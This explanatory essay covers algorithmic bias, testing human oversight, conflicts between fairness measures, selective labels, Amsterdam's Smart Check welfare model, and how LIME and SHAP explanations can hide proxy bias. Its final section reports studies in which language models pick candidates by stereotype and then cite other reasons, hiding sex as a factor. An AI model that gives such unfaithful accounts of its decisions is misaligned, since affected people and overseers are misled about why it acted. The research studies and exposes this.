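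Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that varies with the context. An organisation can therefore use their account to work out what it must prove, but not as proof that any particular reviewer is effective. Epistemic access is especially hard to achieve when the risk is bias, because an officer could understand every file on her desk and still not know that the system's false positive rate is four times as high in one group as in the other.

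The EDPS adopted the four conditions in its 2025 paper on human oversight, which has a disclaimer that it does not set out the EDPS's policy position. The paper lists twelve common assumptions as wrong or unsafe, including that a human operator has real authority to decide and that people and machines make better decisions together. It puts most of the responsibility for meeting the conditions on organisations. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, staff could in theory override automated demands for welfare repayments, but managers wanted high volume, and many employees processed the demands without proper review.

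The EDPS paper, which also draws on Green, recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. It says that organisations should reject some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, instead of relying on reviewers to limit the damage. Believing that oversight can work is therefore compatible with believing that some tools should never be deployed.

### Testing overseers before relying on them

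Walter proposed that the draft AI Act require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use. The test would establish whether people can judge the quality of a system's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest version would compare outcomes under human oversight with those the system would have produced alone. Walter also wants reviewers to receive feedback on their past decisions, which helped participants in an experiment reported in a paper he co-wrote.

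To cover bias, the test would have to measure results by group. In the earlier example, the loan officer overrode flags only in group B. Wrongful refusals fell from 210 to 180, so the officer would appear to have improved the results if the test counted only the total. Measuring by group would show that the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates had doubled.

Another difficulty is that a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Planted cases partly solve this, because the tester knows the right answer. The EDPS paper describes software for airport X-ray screening that inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments, records whether the screener spots them and gives immediate feedback. The EDPS checklist recommends planting similar errors, provided they do not affect real people or operators' performance, and regularly testing how operators decide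 without the system. A lender could plant matched applications from reliable borrowers in both groups, all wrongly flagged, and check whether its officers cleared them equally often. However, officers who suspected a test might behave better than usual.

Supporters of testing human oversight disagree about what should happen when it fails the test. Walter writes that the law should then limit or prohibit human oversight, which might leave the system to decide alone. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, which calls for randomised controlled trials of oversight, argues that if reviewers cannot prevent a system's biases, nobody should deploy it in its current form. Green would agree with the article where the system is untrustworthy. Walter's remedy makes more sense where the system is sound and reviewers are making its decisions worse.

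Some financial regulators also have doubts about relying on a person in the loop. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. Like Green's proposal, this view about governance focuses on the people who run an institution, but it is not evidence that reviewers fail.

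### Replies from defenders of oversight

Defenders of human oversight reply that without a reviewer nobody would be answerable for the decision. Corrêa and colleagues' point about liability supports them, and Elish also thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable. But the head of the agency that chose the tool and the company that built it could also be answerable, and Green's proposal would make both easier to hold to account. Without a reviewer, though, applicants would have nobody who could listen to them and change their results right away. This is a good reason to keep a reviewer, provided she has the time and power to do it.

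Defenders also again compare the system with people deciding unaided, and Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Suppose the lender's officers, working without software, would wrongly refuse 40% of reliable borrowers in group A and 20% in group B. The system alone wrongly flags 30% and 7.5% respectively, and when officers review its flags, the figures fall to 28% and 7%.

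Officers using the software wrongly refuse fewer reliable borrowers in both groups than unaided officers do, although group A's rate is now four times group B's instead of twice. Compared with the system alone, however, the officers prevent only one wrongful refusal in fifteen. The lender would therefore have a reasonable case for adopting the software, but little basis for calling its officers a safeguard. A comparison with unaided decisions helps determine whether to use a system, but testing oversight requires a comparison with the system alone.

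Sterz and colleagues defend human oversight more directly. They point to cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and warn against dismissing oversight before people agree on what would make it effective.

### The factual questions in dispute

Supporters of the two safeguards, Green, and those who want proof that oversight works all accept a role for people in some decisions. Much of their disagreement depends on six factual questions:

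1. Which biases can engineers not remove from data and models? Green's advice to improve a faulty tool or stop using it is easier to follow if the faults are curable. If every usable tool keeps some bias, it matters more whether anyone can catch it.
2. Do explanations show the bias that a model has? Supporters expect them to expose improper grounds for a decision, while the EDPS paper warns that a coherent explanation can make a flawed model look legitimate.
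3. Do people who see explanations decide more fairly? Walter reports that recognising bad advice and correcting it are separate skills, so an explanation could reveal a bias without changing the decision.
4. Do reviewers correct biased advice in experiments? Green believes that they mostly cannot, whereas Sterz and colleagues regard the results as mixed and expect them to depend on the conditions.
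5. What happens when staff oversee real systems? They may know more about their cases than volunteers in an experiment do, but they also have caseloads, targets and managers.
6. Can a reviewer find bias in single cases, or does it appear only in statistics? If it appears only in statistics, even an overseer with authority, time and good intentions would lack the knowledge needed to correct it one file at a time.

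## Which biases cannot be removed from data

Whether engineers can remove a bias depends on its source. Some gaps between groups follow from arithmetic and would remain even if every record were complete and correct. Others exist because a developer chose the wrong outcome to predict, and they shrink when the developer chooses a better one. Engineers can often reduce the bias caused by proxies and missing records, but they have trouble telling how much is left.

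### Why fairness measures conflict

The lender's system in the earlier example has a precision of 70% and misses 30% of defaulters in both groups. Yet it wrongly flags 30% of reliable borrowers in group A and only 7.5% in group B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an equation that explains why a gap like this must appear.

Let p be a group's base rate, which here means the share of its members who will default. Write PPV for precision, FNR for the false negative rate and FPR for the false positive rate. In a group of N borrowers, pN will default, and the system flags all of them except the share it misses. That makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. If 70% of flags are correct, there are 30 wrong flags for every 70 correct ones, or in general (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that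 by the number of reliable borrowers, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With the lender's figures, this becomes:

- Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.30
- Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.075

Only the first factor differs between the groups. It is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the fourfold gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates. When precision and the false negative rate are equal across the groups, the gap disappears only if both groups default at the same rate or the system never flags a reliable borrower.

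Chouldechova used the equation to settle part of a dispute about COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case. Journalists at ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Among 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, a tool with equal precision and equal false negative rates for both groups would have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

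The lender can equalise any two of the three measures and must then accept a gap in the third:

| What the lender equalises | What remains unequal |
|---|---|
| Precision (70%) and false negative rate (30%), as now | It wrongly flags 30% of reliable borrowers in group A and 7.5% in group B |
| Precision (70%) and false positive rate (7.5%) | It misses 82.5% of defaulters in group A and 30% in group B |
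| False negative rate (30%) and false positive rate (30%) | 70% of flags are correct in group A and 37% in group B |

The last row is unattractive as it stands, because the lender would equalize error rates by wrongly refusing an additional 180 reliable borrowers in group B. A better model for group A could equalize error rates without harming anyone in group B. Chouldechova thinks letting precision differ may be the best option in at least some cases, and found that even small differences in precision allow a wide range of error rates. The conflict is unavoidable, but the size of the gaps can vary.

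Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, 30% really have the predicted trait, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the trait receive the same average score in both groups.
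- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the trait also receive the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting them only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The proof assumes that the true share of people with the trait is already known for every combination of inputs, so more records of the same kind would not remove the conflict.

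These results don't justify every gap, since a system may be unfair simply because it is badly built. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the "fairness-accuracy frontier", the set of systems that can't be made fairer, or more accurate for either of two groups, without becoming worse on another of these three measures. A lender can justify a gap as a trade-off only if its system is on that frontier. Otherwise, another system is possible that is better on at least one measure and worse on none. This matters in US employment law, where a hiring practice with a disparate impact can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's legitimate interests.

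### Why overrides cannot escape the conflict

Chouldechova's algebra applies to any set of yes-or-no decisions, whoever makes them, including the final decisions after a loan officer has overridden some of the system's flags. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise note that their theorem holds whether an algorithm or a system of human decision-makers produces the scores.

In the earlier example, officers caught 40% of the wrong flags in each group, so the false positive rate in group A remained four times that in group B. To equalise the rates, they would have had to catch 85% in group A while still catching 40% in group B. That would have created a new inequality in precision, which would be 94% in group A and 80% in group B. About one in 17 of the people still refused in group A would have repaid, compared with one in five in group B.

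Loan officers who have information the model lacks can still reduce the number of mistakes, but they cannot make all the measures equal unless they clear every reliable borrower. People can choose which inequality to accept. That choice has to be a policy for the whole lender, because if each officer favours a different measure, the lender's decisions will reflect a mixture of measures that nobody chose.

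An explanation can only disclose the choice. The lender could tell applicants and regulators that it keeps precision equal across groups and accepts a higher false positive rate in group A. A chart of the inputs that raised one borrower's score would not show this.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

The argument so far depends on recorded outcomes, which Chouldechova warns may be wrong because the outcome of interest is reoffending and many offenders are never identified. According to FBI statistics for 2015, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more readily, some of the difference in base rates is an error in the records, and some of the "unavoidable" conflict comes from that error.

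The best-documented case of a wrong label, meaning a recorded outcome that is a poor measure of what matters, comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that selects patients for programmes with extra nursing and primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

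The tool did not use race as an input, but Black patients at the 97th percentile of its scores averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. The researchers simulated a correction that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. In the simulation, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

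The cause was the label, because the developer wanted to find patients with great health needs but trained the tool to predict health costs. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, for reasons that probably include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. The tool's cost predictions were close to unbiased. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Someone who checked the predictions only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

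Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only what the models predicted. They compared the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores:

| What the model predicts | Black share of top group | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
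| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The change was a disadvantage only for someone trying to find expensive patients. The developer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the developer replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

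Most of the original gap came from a design choice, so a developer would have been wrong to describe it as remaining bias and leave it to explanation and oversight. The remedy, however, requires a better label. The hospital could measure health directly from diagnoses and laboratory results, but police forces cannot measure crime this way because they have no records of the crimes they never discover.

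The hospital's doctors corrected very little of the bias. When considering patients for enrolment, they had information from medical records and insurance claims as well as the score. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Selecting the sickest patients at each score level would have produced 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the comparison doesn't test the doctors' judgement alone. To correct the tool systematically, the doctors would have needed to know that Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score.

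### Proxies and biased inputs

The health tool was biased although its developer had excluded race. A 2020 *Nature* article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, included in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, explains why this often happens. An algorithm that helps judges decide on parole might leave out ethnic origin but keep the number of previous offences, which can reflect years of unequal policing. Keeping such inputs preserves the bias, but removing all of them may leave developers with nothing to predict from.

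A proxy such as the name of a women's college is easier to deal with because it adds little that a recruiter legitimately needs. A count of previous offences is harder, since it combines real information about risk with the effects of past discrimination. Kusner and Loftus recommend causal models, which map how factors influence one another and let a developer ask whether the output would have been different had the person belonged to another group. But several causal models can fit the same data equally well, so the answer depends on assumptions that experiments or expert knowledge must support.

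Even accurately recorded outcomes can reflect discrimination that happened elsewhere. In another of their examples, employers discriminate against disabled people, who then find it harder to repay loans. The lender's records of missed payments are correct, but a model that treats reliable borrowers equally will still pass on the effects of the employers' discrimination. The lender could not remove that unfairness by changing its records.

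### People missing from the records

Some groups are underrepresented in training data because nobody collected enough examples, and developers can collect more. Outcomes that never happened, such as repayment by people whom a lender refused, are harder to recover. This problem, known as selective labels, also affects bail decisions, because a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if it releases that defendant.

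Suppose the lender in the running example refuses everyone its system flags. Its repayment records then cover 500 people in group A, of whom 150 (30%) default, and 800 people in group B, of whom 60 (7.5%) default. These default rates match the false positive rates by coincidence. Reliable borrowers in group A were four times as likely to be refused as those in group B, but a manager who saw only these records might conclude that the lender had been too lenient with group A.

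The lender cannot tell from its recorded outcomes which group has the higher false positive rate. If none of the 500 people refused in group A would have repaid, the rate there is zero. If all of them would have, it is 500 out of 850, or 59%. For group B, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 21%.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that demographic parity depends only on the lender's decisions, so it can be measured without outcomes for rejected applicants. Error measures calculated from accepted applicants miss any disparity among those rejected. The paper considers filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, but the accuracy of the resulting estimate depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

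Missing outcomes can also mislead engineers who try to make a system fairer. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes this problem. Suppose past loan officers approved members of a disadvantaged group only if they looked exceptionally safe. The approved members then have better scores than reliable borrowers in that group as a whole. An engineer sets a separate cut-off for each group so that equal shares of reliable borrowers pass, but can check this only on people who received loans. Because those people were the strongest members of the disadvantaged group, the engineer sets that group's cut-off too high.

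Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants, half from an advantaged group and half from a disadvantaged one, and started with a score that was already as accurate as possible. They then applied a standard fairness correction using data only from approved applicants. Whatever cut-off they chose for the advantaged group, the correction set a higher cut-off for the disadvantaged group than it would have with data on all applicants. It was therefore harsher than necessary on the group that past lenders had treated worse. This doesn't happen in every dataset, but they prove that it will under certain conditions, chiefly when past decision-makers gave one group less benefit of the doubt.

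A lender can partly make up for not knowing whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it has kept their application details, it can give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble them. Liu and colleagues show that this type of correction works for measuring the fairness-accuracy frontier if, among people with the same recorded details, those refused would have behaved like those accepted. The assumption fails if officers turned people down for reasons they didn't record, such as an impression in an interview. Even without the assumption, their method can sometimes identify a single alternative system that is more accurate for both groups and no less equal in its decision rates, whatever the missing outcomes were. Liu and colleagues have not yet published applications of the method to real data. A lender could also approve a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse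 and see who repays, though it would have to bear the extra defaults.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced most of these problems at once. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to identify welfare applications worth investigating. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the project.

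The city built both safeguards into the system. Smart Check used a type of model designed to make its predictions understandable. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an official Dutch entry on the system, one employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. Staff also received instructions and training to counter automation bias.

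The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

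Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against people with a migration background. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
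| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth. The figures imply that investigators judged about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants to be worth investigating. Because the label was subjective, some of that difference may have come from prejudice, and the data couldn't show how much.

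The city chose to equalise the second measure so that the burden of wrongful investigation would be spread evenly. Its engineers reweighted the training data. Among investigation-worthy applicants, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other applicants, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the label. On the test data, the gap in this measure between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as expected from the equation. The city had not checked for bias against full-time parents. The original model had already been more likely to flag them wrongly than other applicants, and this gap widened after the reweighting.

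In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. It also flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversal. Chance may account for some of the reversal, because so few applications were divided among the groups. When the city re-ran its analysis, it reproduced the main findings but not all of the earlier results.

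Project manager Paul de Koning told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the system wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own tests had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. According to the Pulitzer Center article, Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this a decision in favour of another biased process.

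Amsterdam tried only one technique to correct Smart Check's bias, and more time might have produced a better model, so the failure does not prove that the bias was impossible to remove. But the case gives good reason to distrust a correction that engineers have verified only on old data. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had also warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. Each division into smaller groups leaves fewer cases in which to measure a gap. The city discovered the reversal in the pilot because it counted wrong flags by group after staff had checked them.

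### What each kind of bias demands of the safeguards

The table below shows how far engineers can reduce each kind of bias and what explanation and oversight would have to do about the bias that remains.

| Kind of bias | Can engineers reduce it? | What could an explanation show? | What would a reviewer need to know to correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between fairness measures | Better prediction can shrink the gaps, but cannot close them all while base rates differ and errors remain | Which measure the organisation equalises and which gap it accepts | The error rates of each group after review, and the organisation's policy on which gap to accept |
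| Wrong label | Often, if a better measure of the outcome exists; a new label removed 84% of the disparity in the health tool | What the model predicts, if the developer states it; the weights of the inputs do not reveal that the label is wrong | How the recorded outcome differs from the real one in each group, such as how sick patients with equal costs are |
| Proxies and biased inputs | Partly; removing them can also remove useful information | That the model relied on a suspicious input, if the explanation is faithful | That the input is linked to a protected attribute, and how much of its weight is legitimate |
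| Outcomes missing for refused people | Partly, with data on all applicants, random approvals or assumptions that are hard to check | Who is missing from the records, if the developer documents it | How the people refused in the past would have turned out |
| Bias that appears or reverses in use | Sometimes, by correcting the model again and retesting it on new cases | Which inputs drove the new decisions, but not whether the errors are now unequal | Up-to-date error rates by group, from checks on people whom the system flagged and people whom it didn't |

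## Whether explanations show the bias a model has

Amsterdam's engineers built Smart Check so that people could understand its predictions, but the city found the bias by counting the cases it wrongly flagged. An explanation might still reveal bias earlier or show which input causes it. How well it does this depends on how it assigns influence to the inputs.

### How LIME and SHAP give weights to inputs

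Suppose a lender predicts the risk of default with a simple formula. It starts at 10%, adds half a percentage point for every €1,000 of debt, subtracts one point for every year in the current job, and adds 12 points if the applicant attended a women's college. The lender also enters the applicant's sex, but the formula gives it no weight. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) trained a loan model to be biased against applicants from women's colleges so that they could study how people respond to the bias.

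One applicant is a woman who owes €40,000, has been in her job for two years and attended a women's college. Her predicted risk is 10 + 20 − 2 + 12 = 40%.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It explains her result in four steps:

1. The software makes many altered copies of her application, for instance with less debt or a different college.
2. It runs the lender's model on every copy and records the predicted risk.
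3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. It fits a simple formula with only a few inputs to the recorded risks. The weights in this formula are the explanation.

Here LIME would recover something close to the lender's formula, because that formula is simple. With a complex model, LIME's formula holds only for applications similar to hers. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an input can matter for one prediction but not for the model as a whole, or the reverse.

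Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the average prediction for all applicants, then adds one applicant's details one at a time and records how much each detail moves the prediction. Because the order can affect these amounts, SHAP averages them over all possible orders. The resulting weights add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

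If a formula adds up its inputs and the inputs are independent of each other, each weight can be calculated directly by multiplying the input's coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose that, on average, applicants owe €30,000 and have five years in the job, half are women, and a quarter attended a women's college. The average risk is then 23%.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Calculation | SHAP weight (points) |
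|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt (€1,000s) | 40 | 30 | 0.5 × (40 − 30) | +5 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | −1 × (2 − 5) | +3 |
| Women's college (yes = 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 12 × (1 − 0.25) | +9 |
| Sex (woman = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 × (1 − 0.5) | 0 |
| Total | | | 40 − 23 | +17 |

### Why a zero weight on sex does not mean equal treatment

In this example, half of the women attended a women's college and none of the men did. If women and men have the same debts and job histories on average, the average predicted risk is 26% for women and 20% for men. The lender could produce the same six-point gap by ignoring college and adding six points for every woman. SHAP would give sex a weight of +3 for each woman and −3 for each man, and a reviewer would see at once that the model used it. With the college formula, SHAP gives sex a weight of zero for everyone.

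The same pattern appeared when Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) tested *FairLint-DL*, a tool for finding bias in datasets. They trained a neural network on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. SHAP gave race an importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education. Yet the ratio of favourable prediction rates between racial groups was 0.564, where 1 would be parity. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race affected the predictions through proxies. The ratio is rough because the tool splits each attribute into two groups, while the data contained five racial categories. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in income.

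A different version of SHAP can give sex some weight. The shortcut above applies to the "interventional" version, which measures how the prediction changes when the software changes one input and keeps the others fixed. The "conditional" version measures how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the value of an input, including what that value reveals about the other inputs. Learning that the applicant is a woman raises her expected risk by three points, because half of the women attended a women's college. If her college is already known, learning her sex adds nothing. SHAP averages these two orders, which gives sex a weight of +1.5 and reduces the weight of college from +9 to +7.5.

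Researchers disagree about which version to use, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version tests the model on implausible people, such as a man who attended a women's college. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) favours the interventional version for applicants who want to know why a model made its prediction. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that crediting an input the model doesn't use can help to diagnose redlining, in which a neighbourhood stands in for race. A loan officer who sees a zero beside "sex" therefore needs to know which version produced it. Even if she sees the conditional weight of 1.5 points, she cannot learn from it that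 the gap between women and men is six points.

The officer also needs to recognise the proxy. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes "proxy capacity" (an input is linked to a protected attribute) from "proxy use" (the input affects the predictions). The chart shows that the model used the college, but not that the college indicates sex. A women's college is easy to recognise, but a proxy can also consist of several inputs, which *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls a complex proxy. If occupation, postcode and surname together indicate ethnicity, each may have a small weight and look harmless.

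### Attributing the gap itself

Even a perfectly accurate account of one decision covers only one person, so it cannot show a gap between two groups' averages or error rates. The applicant's chart and that of a man whom the lender refused because of his debts are both correct, but neither contains the 26% or the 20%.

Someone who collects the charts and sorts them by sex can see that the average SHAP weight on college is +3 for women and −3 for men, a difference equal to the six-point gap. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposes using SHAP in this way, over a whole dataset, to detect discrimination. The lender must know each applicant's sex to do this.

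Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, propose a more direct method, which divides the group gap itself among the inputs. They begin with a fairness score, S, that measures the gap. In their parole example it is the model's precision for the majority group minus its precision for the minority group. The software then shuffles one input, j, at random among all the people, runs the model again and recalculates the score. It repeats this K times. The input's contribution to the gap is:

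i<sub>j</sub> = S − (1/K) × (S<sub>1j</sub> + S<sub>2j</sub> + … + S<sub>Kj</sub>)

Here S<sub>1j</sub> is the score after the first shuffle of input j, S<sub>2j</sub> is the score after the second, and so on. An input that contributes nothing to the gap gets about zero, because shuffling it does not change the gap.

The formula also works with other measures of the gap. For the lender, let S be the average risk for women minus the average risk for men, which is six points. Shuffling the college column spreads women's colleges evenly across both sexes, so on average the gap disappears and college gets 6 − 0 = 6. Shuffling debt, years in the job or sex leaves the gap at six points, so each gets 6 − 6 = 0. The zero beside sex is no longer misleading, because the chart also shows that women have a higher average risk and that the college input accounts for the whole gap.

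Like interventional SHAP, shuffling has the drawback of creating records of men who attended women's colleges. It can also miss a complex proxy. If a model penalises an applicant when either her college or her membership of an alumnae club indicates that she is a woman, shuffling the college alone may leave much of the gap in place. Measuring a gap in precision or error rates also requires reliable data on outcomes, which the lender does not have for the people it refused. Daish and colleagues proposed the formula but did not test whether it finds the sources of bias in a real model. The charts in their experiment with people showed randomly generated values.

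### Tests on models with known flaws

Researchers can test an explanation method by building a fault into a model and checking whether the explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One of their models estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays. They added a hospital's tag to the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to associate the tag with that group. To confirm the fault, they added the tag to other images and checked that the model assigned more than 85% of them to that group.

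The four attribution methods the researchers tested usually highlighted the tag in images that contained it. But an engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it, and on those images the methods did not reliably show that anything was wrong. The methods did worse with a less visible fault, a blurred background. They also produced false alarms, highlighting the tag even for a model that did not use it.

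Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Without explanations, the median rating of the faulty model was 4. Among people who did not know what fault to look for, explanations lowered the median to 3, so they doubted the model but did not reject it. When the researchers told participants about the possible faults, only one explanation method led them to reject the model, with a median of 2. That method measures how much a concept the user names in advance, such as the tag, influences the model.

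These 2022 results concern images, and the attribution methods tested did not include LIME or SHAP. They may not carry over to loan records, where the inputs have names that an officer can read. LIME has exposed faults in text models. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a model that distinguished writing about Christianity from writing about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. Later in 2022, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* proposed another way to compare methods and argued that some explanations may detect unknown faults. The evidence does not show that attribution always fails, but it favours checking for a specific suspected proxy over relying on a chart to reveal one.

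### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Explanations can also be less accurate for one group than for another. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the simple model behind an explanation gave the same answer as the model it was supposed to explain. On records of about 20,000 law students, the explanation method LIME matched a neural network 21.4 percentage points less often for the worst-served racial group than on average. On income data, the match rate differed by 20.6 points between men and women. The differences were no more than 2.4 points for data on intensive care patients and on reoffending.

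SHAP showed no gaps when it used all the inputs, because its weights must add up to the model's prediction. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, as designers often do to keep a chart readable. Training LIME's simple models to do better on their worst mistakes reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets but did not eliminate them.

Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that such errors can distort the apparent bias, because the gap between groups in the explanation equals the gap in the real model plus the difference between the explanation's average errors for the two groups. If an explanation understates women's risk by four points on average and is right about men, the lender's six-point gap would look like two points. A company can also deliberately produce explanations that make an unfair model look fair.

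*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) describes studies of race and gender disparities in several other attribution methods and investigates why LIME produces such disparities. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) add that equally good explanations would not be enough if some groups were less able to understand and act on them.

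### When language models give their own reasons

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can explain its decision in ordinary sentences. It generates these sentences much as it generates any other text, so they are not a record of the calculation that produced the decision. Developers can also have a model write out its reasoning before it answers, a method known as chain-of-thought.

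Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that models' explanations of their answers can hide social bias. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Turpin and colleagues gave models ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence that could make either person a slightly more plausible answer. The models sometimes chose according to a stereotype and cited the weak evidence as the reason.

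Matton and colleagues give a similar example about hiring a nurse. GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man with a 26-year-old woman and chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex. The researchers also compared, on 30 questions, how much each detail changed a model's answers with how often its explanations cited that detail. On this measure, the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored no better than GPT-3.5, though the sample was too small for a firm ranking.

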